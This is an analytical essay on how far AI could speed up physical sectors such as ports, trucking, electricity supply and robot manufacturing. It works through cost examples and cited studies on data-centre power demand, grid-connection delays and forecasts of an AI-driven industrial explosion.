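Automation was one of the main disputes when dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, agreed to a contract that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment and protects jobs when employers introduce machines that still need some human control. Employers argue that automated cranes can stack containers more tightly, so a port can grow without more land. The union argues that the cranes destroy jobs without moving containers any faster.

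The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but also reduced productivity by 7 to 15 percent. Automation can lower a port's wage bill without relieving congestion, and the port has to recover the price of the equipment before its customers benefit.

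Road capacity limits both human-driven and driverless trucks. Congestion cost American trucking $128.2 billion in 2024 and wasted 1.24 billion driver hours, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI finds highway congestion costs trucking industry $128.2 billion* (2026). That is about 620,000 people each spending a 2,000-hour working year in traffic. Planning software can send some trucks at quieter times, but congestion could get worse if driverless freight becomes cheap enough to attract more traffic. Moving freight to rail helps only where there is room for more trains, and a busy single-track line may need new track to make room.

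Better information can relieve a physical bottleneck at borders. Suppose 100 trucks an hour reach a crossing, officers inspect 10 percent of them, and the inspection bay can handle eight an hour. The queue grows by two trucks every hour, however quickly AI fills in the forms. If more accurate documents let officers choose which trucks to inspect more carefully and inspect only 7 percent, the queue disappears without a new bay. Customs authorities have to trust the data first, because inspecting fewer trucks could also help smugglers.

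The last few metres of a delivery are often the hardest to automate. Someone has to strap a pump to a flatbed trailer and check the straps on the way. At the pumping station, a crane operator lifts it off, perhaps in a muddy yard with a power line overhead. If a driverless truck waits two hours for the crane, its owner pays no driver for those hours, but the truck still misses its next load.

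## Energy: cheaper project development and AI's own demand for power

A 5 percent cut in the price of power would save $600 a year on running the water pump, while halving the maker's engineering and legal bill would save a one-off $300. AI could lower power prices by making power plants and grid connections cheaper and quicker to develop, but it can also raise them because data centres use a lot of electricity.

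### What an electricity bill pays for

The table divides an invented monthly household bill of $200 for 1,250 kilowatt-hours, or 16 cents each.

| Part of the bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| Power plant equipment, such as solar panels and turbines | $35 |
| Construction work at the plants | $14 |
| Soft costs of the plants | $21 |
| Fuel, repairs and other running costs | $30 |
| Grid: power lines, transformers and their upkeep | $80 |
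| Retail: billing, customer service and taxes | $20 |

The first three lines are the plants' capital cost, $70, which includes the financing: interest for lenders and a return for investors. Fuel and running costs bring generation to $100. If AI halves the soft costs, the percentage saving shrinks on its way to the household:

1. Soft costs are 30 percent of capital cost, so capital cost falls 15 percent.
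2. Capital is 70 percent of generation cost, so generation cost falls 10.5 percent.
3. Generation is half of the bill, so the bill falls 5.25 percent, or $10.50.

This works out at 0.84 cents per kilowatt-hour, if customers get the whole saving and every plant is new. Existing plants save nothing, because they have already paid their engineers and lawyers. If new plants supply a fifth of the power, the bill falls by only about 1 percent, unless competition from them forces older plants to charge less. The example also leaves out the grid's soft costs, such as surveys and permits for new lines.

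### Levelised cost and the value of a year

Energy companies compare plants by their *levelised cost of electricity*, the constant price per kilowatt-hour that would cover all of a plant's costs over its life:

*levelised cost = (capital cost × capital recovery factor + yearly running costs) / yearly output + fuel cost per kilowatt-hour*

*capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here *r* is the yearly cost of finance and *n* is the plant's life in years. At 7 percent over 30 years the factor is 0.0806, so the owner has to collect $80.60 a year for every $1,000 invested.

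The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* put the price of a large solar farm without batteries at $1,120 per kilowatt in early 2025, plus $20 a year for upkeep. If each kilowatt produces 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the levelised cost is:

*($1,120 × 0.0806 + $20) / 2,000 = $0.055*

Capital accounts for 82 percent of those 5.5 cents, so halving soft costs that make up 30 percent of capital costs would save 12 percent of the total. A gas plant would save less because fuel makes up much of its cost. Cutting the financing rate from 7 to 6 percent would also save 8 percent.

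The interest saved by finishing a year earlier depends on how much the developer has already spent when the delay occurs. A 100-megawatt farm at this price costs $112 million. If the finished farm waits a year for a grid connection, the owner pays $7.8 million in interest at 7 percent, nearly half as much as halving the soft costs would save. But if AI removes a year from the early permit stage, when the developer has spent perhaps $3 million, the interest saved is only $210,000. Removing either delay gets buyers the power a year sooner, which can matter more than the interest if power is scarce.

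### Soft costs in solar and nuclear power

Small solar projects have the highest soft costs relative to their size. *Solar Soft Costs*, from the US solar industry's trade association, SEIA, puts them at 65 percent of the cost of a home system, up from 58 percent in 2014. That figure includes installation labour, marketing and sales, so design and permits are only part of it. An 8-kilowatt home system costs $23,600 by the U.S. Department of Energy's benchmarks, but would cost $8,960 at a solar farm's price per kilowatt. AI can plan the panel layout from aerial photographs and fill in the permit forms, but a crew still has to install the panels.

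Most of the past savings on large solar farms came from equipment. Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues (2025) found in *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* that the cost of building a large solar farm fell 83 percent between 2010 and 2024, while panel prices fell roughly 90 percent. Costs have been fairly flat since 2021, partly because the rush to build made land and connection studies more expensive.

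In 2025 the price of large solar installations rose by 11 to 14 percent, depending on the type of mounting, according to pv magazine's *US solar installations reach 43 GW in 2025 despite slowdown* (2026). One reason was a 35 percent rise in the overhead and profit margins of the firms that engineer and build them, as developers hurried to meet tax-credit deadlines. Customers therefore paid more, even if AI reduced those firms' engineering costs.

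Nuclear power provides the best historical argument for cutting soft costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of a standard US reactor into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, scheduling and site supervision caused 72 percent of the increase in that cost.

Cheaper drawings would have prevented only some of that increase. According to records from the time, the causes were new safety rules, design changes during construction, rework and low morale among workers. AI could help most by finding clashes in the design before anyone pours concrete, or by producing designs that need less material and less work on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that hourly output per worker at recent plants was as low as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. By 2020 the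 estimate for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. If the owners of such a project have already borrowed $20 billion at 7 percent, another year of construction adds $1.4 billion in interest.

### Whether the document or the decision causes the delay

Several organisations are trying to use AI to speed up the paperwork for permits and licences. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is developing PermitAI, which searches past environmental reviews and helps officials draft new ones. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a system that assembles engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications, which people then check. They gave no measured time saving in the announcement.

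Even a large cut in the time it takes to write a nuclear application would bring the power only slightly sooner. Suppose a company takes 12 months to write the application, the regulator takes 18 months to review it, and construction takes six years. Halving the writing time would shorten the total by six months, or about 6 percent. AI could also shorten the review by helping the regulator, but the regulator's staff would still have to satisfy themselves that the reactor is safe.

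Projects can wait for government decisions even when their paperwork is ready. According to pv magazine (2026), a US Department of the Interior memorandum on solar and wind projects affects roughly 30 percent of large solar farms at an early stage of development. It sends decisions that staff used to make to the Secretary's office for extra review. Even a perfect application written by AI cannot shorten that review. Tax rules can delay projects too. *US Solar Market Insight* (Davis, Leyva Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers postponed completing several gigawatts of solar farms in 2025 so that they could start other projects in time to qualify for tax credits.

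Towns can automate the permit decision itself for rooftop solar. SolarAPP+, a program from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, checks a standard design against the building code and issues the permit immediately. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model. A town or regulator can't hand over the decision on a reactor or power line so easily, because these projects have too many unusual features and too many people with a stake in the outcome.

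Opponents of energy projects can use AI too, just as both sides in a lawsuit can. Suppose an agency receives 500 objections to a power line and spends half an hour answering each, or 250 hours. AI cuts the time per answer to 10 minutes but also helps opponents send 2,000 distinct objections, so the agency needs 333 hours. Opponents of data centres, which about 70 percent of Americans do not want near them, can use the same tools, so AI-assisted objections could slow growth in electricity demand as well as supply.

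### Waiting for the grid

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to work out whether its output would overload lines or transformers, and who should pay for any upgrades. The typical US project completed in 2024 took 55 months from its connection request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) shows signs of improvement, with a median wait of 4.8 years for projects completed in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

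Automation can speed up grid connection studies. According to EnergyNow (2026), the maker of the SUGAR program says several regions have used it to automate them, with "significant time savings", but gives no figure. Google and PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, announced in April 2025 that they would develop AI tools for connection requests.

The studies are only part of the wait. The American Public Power Association reports that in 2025 the median time from a connection request to a signed agreement was well over three years, and from request to operation over five. Even if the grid operator offered an agreement on the first day, roughly two years of construction and equipment deliveries would remain.

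Making applications cheaper to prepare could also lengthen the queue for grid connections. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, so operators processed nearly 8 gigawatts of requests for each gigawatt built. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement, and the operator may then have to redo its studies for the projects behind them. If AI lets a developer apply at ten sites as easily as at two, deposits and deadlines will matter more than software speed.

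AI can also get more out of the existing grid. Software can predict when a transformer is about to fail, or how much extra power a line can carry when wind cools it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) paper *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using AI in the agency's survey of energy companies. If companies overcome such barriers, better control of factories, buildings and vehicles could save 3 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035. However, the IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could add 1 to 4 percent to energy demand by then.

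Fusion power would be a much bigger benefit. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used AI to control the magnets that hold superheated plasma in place in an experimental reactor. In October 2025 DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that is building a larger reactor. Controlling the plasma is one of several hard problems in fusion, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet, so this work cannot lower electricity bills for now.

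### How much power data centres need

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of global demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but a request to an agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. The IEA's forecast has hardly changed since 2025, because equipment shortages are limiting construction even though investment is rising rapidly.

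The United States will feel the effect much more than most countries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. According to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026), data centres use about 4.5 percent now and will account for more than 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next five years.

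### Evidence that data centres raise prices

PJM pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year, and sets the price by auction. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that this price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, and was $325 for 2028/29. Price caps stopped it from going higher in the last three auctions. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the data centres' share is roughly $94 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

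Customers are paying largely for data centres that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's costs to data centres, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of those projects never open, households will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

High prices have so far attracted very few new power plants. PJM reported that new plants and upgrades to old ones provided only 524.7 megawatts in the latest auction, or 0.4 percent of the capacity on offer. According to New Jersey's investigation, this is because of uncertainty about how many data centres will be built and about PJM's plans to change its own rules. Both uncertainties would remain even if engineering and legal work were free.

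*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data centres they have announced there, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year, even with all the necessary power plants and lines built at the lowest cost. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new lines. A household that uses 1,250 kilowatt-hours in a month would pay $20.50 more that month, about twice what it saved in the soft-cost example.

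The result depends heavily on where companies can build power plants. If they can put new gas plants beside the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. The location of the data centres matters too. With no new plants or lines, adding 5 gigawatts of demand at Childress, in north-west Texas, would leave 18.7 terawatt-hours unmet in a season, compared with at most 0.14 in Houston or Austin. Developers are also unlikely to build every data centre they announce. If they build half, the wholesale part of the increase would be 0.71 cents instead of 1.12.

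*AI for AI* (2026) is bleaker about Texas, estimating that average wholesale prices would roughly double within a decade if data centres kept growing at the projected pace and nobody built new supply. The estimate is a useful measure of what new supply is worth but a poor forecast, because high prices give companies a reason to build.

### Evidence that large buyers can lower prices

Large buyers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else if serving them costs less than the utility's current average. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year at an average cost of 16 cents, much of it for lines and plants it has already built. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving it costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average falls to 15.3 cents. If it costs 20 cents, because the utility needs new plants and lines, the average rises to 16.7 cents.

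Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average US household's electricity rates by about 6 percent. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways, but the 1947 plan should have little direct effect on today's power prices once the study adjusts for population and income.

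The method is clever but imperfect. The highway plan predicts the location of data centres only moderately well, and highways also attract factories and warehouses, whose demand for power could lower rates in the same way. Still, other evidence from those years points in the same direction. Virginia, where data centres use over 20 percent of the electricity, had about average price increases. *AI for AI* cites a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle in which real prices fell in the states where demand grew most. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) mentions a contrary result from Georgia Tech, which found a small average rise in rates across some US counties after their first data centre arrived.

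These results are compatible with the price jump in PJM, because most of the evidence for lower rates stops in 2024, when many regions still had spare capacity. PJM's first very expensive capacity year began in June 2025. PJM's auction also differs from the utility in the example because it pays old plants the same high price as new ones. At the 2024/25 price, the capacity that cost $16.4 billion in the latest auction would have cost about $1.5 billion. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers, or slow permits, could reverse their result. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that war in the Middle East has made gas-fired power more expensive in many regions, so the effect of growing demand will be hard to isolate in bills from 2026.

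Technology companies can also pay for new supply directly. In March 2026 seven of them signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from the cost of their data centres, and they have led a rise in contracts for new solar farms. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that they cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to either bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. That would protect other customers from the high price even if the data centres' forecasts proved wrong.

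### Turbines, transformers and electricians

Data centres that supply their own power still compete for the equipment to generate it. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. A gas plant that serves only a data centre needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks that take years to clear. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that prices of some other data-centre inputs, such as memory chips, have risen too.

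A 30 percent rise in equipment prices would add $10.50 to the $200 bill, cancelling the whole saving from halving soft costs. Expensive equipment also changes what companies build. In the Texas model, if gas plants beside data centres cost 25 percent more, the cheapest plan includes 19.3 gigawatts of new transmission instead of about 5. Those lines also need transformers, permits and electricians.

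Data centres and solar farms compete for the same electricians. AI can plan the work and help a less experienced electrician find a fault, but most of the job is manual and the law often requires a licence. Apprentices take several years to qualify, so the number of electricians will rise more slowly than investment in data centres.

### When cheaper development would outweigh higher demand

In the short run, faster development is worth more than lower engineering costs, because data centres can open before the power plants to supply them are ready. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) found a similar lag in grid construction three years after the first data centre arrived, using county data from 2010 to 2024. Suppose a data centre opens in two years but its power plants take five. If the shortage adds 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to the price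 of electricity, the household with the $200 bill pays an extra $300 a year, or $900 over three years. Cutting the plants' development time to three years would save the household $600, nearly five times the yearly saving from halving soft costs.

AI could plausibly deliver that gain where studies and applications cause most of the delay and the developer can get turbines and transformers in time. Texas is a better candidate than PJM, where even very high prices have not brought new plants. A utility with spare capacity may not need faster development, since a data centre that pays its share of the existing lines can lower everyone's rates. In a region already short of power, cheaper development would probably not make up for the extra demand unless data centres paid for their own supply or agreed to use less power during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained.

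## Robots and the case for rapid growth in physical output

Turbines, transformers and power lines are scarce because people can make and install only so many a year. Robots that could do this work would ease the shortage, and robots that could also build more robots might end it. This is the best argument that the physical sectors will follow knowledge services. Once AI can do engineering and management cheaply, it can also direct machines that do manual work. Factories can make more of these machines far faster than a country can raise and train more workers.

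### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, divide the process into three stages.

**People directed by AI.** Davidson and Hadshar argue that physical output could rise tenfold within a few years in the stage when AI directs human workers. For example, an AI system watching through a camera could tell a new foundry worker when the sand is ready for pouring. Three gains would multiply: manual workers would get more done, firms would be better run, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI would take up manual work.

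If the three gains were equal, each would have to be about 2.15-fold, but two of them have fairly clear limits. If we assume that 40 percent of workers do manual jobs now, moving everyone else into manual work would multiply the number of manual workers by 2.5. Firms could also be better run. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. An average plant that caught up with the 90th percentile might make 40 percent more. Together these two gains would give 3.5-fold growth, so each worker would also have to become nearly three times as productive.

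The gaps between plants have been measured, but it is mostly an assumption that AI advice can close them, that lawyers will retrain as foundry workers, and that the gains multiply in full. Making ten times as many castings would also require more furnaces, because running a 40-hour-a-week foundry around the clock gives only about four times the hours, before subtracting time for maintenance. A doubling or tripling of output in this stage is more plausible.

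**Self-expanding robot factories.** Robots then replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about a year with current physical technology. The doubling time depends on how much new equipment the robots and factories can produce each year relative to their own value. For example, if $10 million of robots and factories produces $7 million of new ones a year, after the cost of materials and repairs, and the new ones start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year. They assume that AI does all the mental work and that robots can do every manual job in the chain, including mining and toolmaking. Later doublings could be faster as production methods improve.

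**Very small-scale manufacturing.** In the last stage, tiny machines would build products from atoms or molecules. Davidson and MacAskill call this "atomically precise manufacturing" in *When will AI transform the physical world?* and discuss doubling times as short as a week. Some bacteria copy themselves in under an hour, so fast copying at that scale is possible, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself like this and also makes products such as pumps. This stage is much more speculative than the other two.

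### Binder's calculation from US industry data

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, uses input-output tables to reach a similar doubling time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to this and asks what would happen if it arrived. The full calculation is in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and has five steps:

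1. Take the US tables for 2017 and list what each of 398 industries buys from the others per dollar of output (table *A*).
2. List the machines and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output (*B*), and how much of them it must replace each year (*D*).
3. Remove the workers and add robots and computing. A $30,000 robot that runs almost nonstop replaces about four full-time workers. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130.
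4. Assume that nobody consumes anything, so all spare output becomes new machines and buildings.
5. Find the highest rate, *g*, at which every industry can grow together.

If *x* lists the output of each industry, the condition is:

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Output has to cover materials and parts, worn-out equipment and new equipment. With only one industry, this simplifies to:

*g = (1 − a − d) / b*

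Suppose a factory needs 70 cents of machines and buildings for each dollar of yearly output, and spends 50 cents of that dollar on materials and parts and 8 cents on replacement equipment. Reinvesting the remaining 42 cents can expand its capital by 60 percent a year (0.42/0.70). With continuous growth at that rate, output doubles in about 14 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be nobody to run extra machines. Binder's robots remove the labor limit. The table gives the doubling times as Binder adds complications, and each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

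| Years to double output | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel cost twice as much | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and installation take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Part 3 of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that factories redesigned for robots could double output in four to eight months.

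The calculation assumes that each industry keeps using its 2017 methods, apart from the missing workers. It also treats the United States as a closed economy, although American factories import many machine tools. The tables record dollars rather than tonnes or numbers of machines, which is a problem because one category can contain very different products. "Machinery" includes simple conveyors and highly precise machine tools, and an industry that can make ten times as many conveyors may not be able to make ten times as many precision tools.

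Machine tools are also scarce at the start. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output now, but would make up 17.1 percent in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping consumption at today's level. Electricity output, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the whole economy, takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now. If plants run around the clock, it takes 2.4 years, or about four with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. These are best cases, because the model assumes a planner who always chooses the right investments.

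Binder expects this growth to raise the prices of physical goods in the short run, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Households would benefit only as the owners of the new factories sold them goods instead of reinvesting everything.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The calculation also depends on a robot doing as much work in an hour as a person. A robot's hourly cost is:

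*purchase price / lifetime working hours + power + upkeep + supervision*

A $30,000 robot that works 12,000 hours over its life costs $2.50 an hour before power, upkeep and labor. If it draws one kilowatt, power adds 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it works 4,000 hours a year and annual upkeep costs 10 percent of its price, upkeep adds 75 cents. A technician who costs $40 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $4. The total is $7.35 an hour, about a third of which is the robot's purchase price. If each technician can look after only two robots, the total rises to $23.35.

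Speed and reliability can change the answer even more. Suppose a worker in the pump factory costs $32 an hour and moves 60 parts in that time. Each time the robot drops or misplaces a part, a person has to fix it, which costs $5. The table shows the cost of moving the same 60 parts with a robot that costs $7.35 an hour.

| Share of parts the robot gets wrong | As fast as a person | Half as fast | 30% as fast |
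|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7.65 | $15.00 | $24.80 |
| 1% | $10.35 | $17.70 | $27.50 |
| 5% | $22.35 | $29.70 | $39.50 |

A robot that gets 95 percent of parts right and works at half the speed of a human worker saves almost no money. This comparison leaves out the cost of fitting the robot into the factory, but it also leaves out the worker's mistakes, which would make the robot look better.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. This assumes the robot works nonstop at a person's speed and has no other costs. At half that speed, for 4,000 hours a year and with the upkeep, power and supervision costs above, it would take about nine months, ignoring mistakes. Most factory owners would still be very happy with that. The argument therefore depends on the robot doing the job reliably rather than on a six-week payback.

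Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls 20 percent each time production doubles, as happened with solar power. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year, the cost falls to $30,000 after 5.4 doublings, at about 420,000 robots a year, and to $10,000 at about 13 million a year. Todd expects a robot to cost less than $10,000, and less than $1 an hour to run, when production reaches around a billion a year.

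### Robots at work in late 2026

Most factory robots are mechanical arms that repeat programmed movements such as welding or lifting. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) report that factories worldwide had 5 million robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 during the year. At that rate, the total would double in about eight years. Manufacturers worldwide have 152 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. US installations rose 11 percent to 38,000, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

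Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, but from a tiny base. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide for the first half of the year. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes an industry official who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same period.

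Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60 percent of the 22,000 robots it counted in the first half. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent. About 2,900 humanoids therefore went to manufacturing in six months, roughly one for every hundred conventional factory robots at the 2025 rate. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. TechNode classes over 70 percent of the robots in its count as industrial or commercial, but "commercial" can include robots that greet shoppers.

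The robots' factory jobs are mostly carrying, sorting and inspecting. AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot has tested its robots at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH, which sells to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

Most evidence on the robots' speed comes from their makers. In early 2026 UBTECH's Michael Tam told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at some tasks, such as stacking boxes. At the costs in the example, a robot working at that rate would still be cheaper than the $32 worker if it made few mistakes. The American company Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, or 72 an hour.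 Figure aimed to place more than 99 percent of them correctly, but a 1 percent failure rate would still mean about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. The robots' forearms broke down more often than any other component.

Prices are already close to the $30,000 in Binder's calculation, though for less capable robots. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids, so their average price was at most about $31,000. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) estimates that the components of an advanced humanoid cost about three times as much as those of an entry-level one. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists dexterity, time between breakdowns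 and safety around people as obstacles alongside cost.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, calculate that a basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and that the world makes about 3 million a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, factories could build only 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings would allow far more. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

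Denain and Rivière also estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. IDC (2026), which does not assume such a breakthrough, forecasts 510,000 in 2030. The figures differ mostly because they assume different robot capabilities, and today's shipment numbers can't show which assumption is right.

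### Construction, ore, power and land

In introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar position in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) after reviewing nine objections. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

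**Construction time.** Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. In Binder's model, with plants running around the clock, a two-year delay before new buildings are usable lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.4. Binder replies that robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months, though that speed is a guess. Binder also calculates that the average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders do not buy all the materials on the first day.

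Chip plants are a harder case. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* questions whether even AI that does all office work would speed up their construction much. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder answers a similar objection by saying that chips need only a small share of total capital, and that companies can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. But an input can limit output even if it accounts for a small share of cost, and Binder concedes that a larger industry category could hide a bottleneck.

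Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5 percent metal, down from 2 percent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.25 percent, which would take twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the energy needed could rise a hundredfold or more. Binder argues that higher ore costs would still slow growth very little, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. This argument addresses the cost of ore better than the time needed to find a deposit, get a permit and open a mine, which often takes more than a decade.

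**Energy.** Quadrupling the economy with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder replies that solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could take over, though growth would be slower. With plants running around the clock, the doubling time would be about 1.5 years with solar power and 1.4 with nuclear, compared with 0.9 for today's mix. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough. The first doubling of electricity is the more immediate problem. In Binder's model it takes about four years, less than a typical US power project now takes to connect to the grid.

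There is enough land for the factories and solar farms that rapid growth would require. By Denain and Rivière's figures, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Doubling US electricity generation with solar farms would take roughly 20,000 square miles, somewhat less than the area of West Virginia, assuming six acres per megawatt and 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt of capacity.

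Getting permission to use the land is harder. Binder argues that regulation will slow growth but is unlikely to stop it, because a state or country that refuses robot factories will see its neighbours get rich from them. This is a good argument for factories, which can move, but a weaker one for power lines, which have to reach customers, and mines, which have to be where the ore is. Rivals might also agree on limits, although Binder doubts that every country would keep to them.

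### Demand and investment

Output can keep doubling every year only if there is demand for it. When a reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day, Binder replied that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so human wants could support very fast growth for several years, if people have the money. Workers who have lost their wages to robots may not have it, unless they own shares in the factories or receive some of the income through government transfers. Companies and governments could also keep buying machines and weapons to compete with each other, but this demand would not make households better off.

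The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge" assumption that doubling the machines always doubles output. If doubling them raises output even slightly less, growth eventually slows, and how soon depends on the size of the shortfall. If output is proportional to capital to the power of 0.9, for example, doubling capital raises output by 87 percent. Provided that owners reinvest a constant share of output and machines wear out slowly, capital still grows at 79 percent of its original rate after a tenfold increase, and at half that rate after a thousandfold increase. The objection is therefore weak against forecasts of a tenfold rise, though it is strong against forecasts of endless growth.

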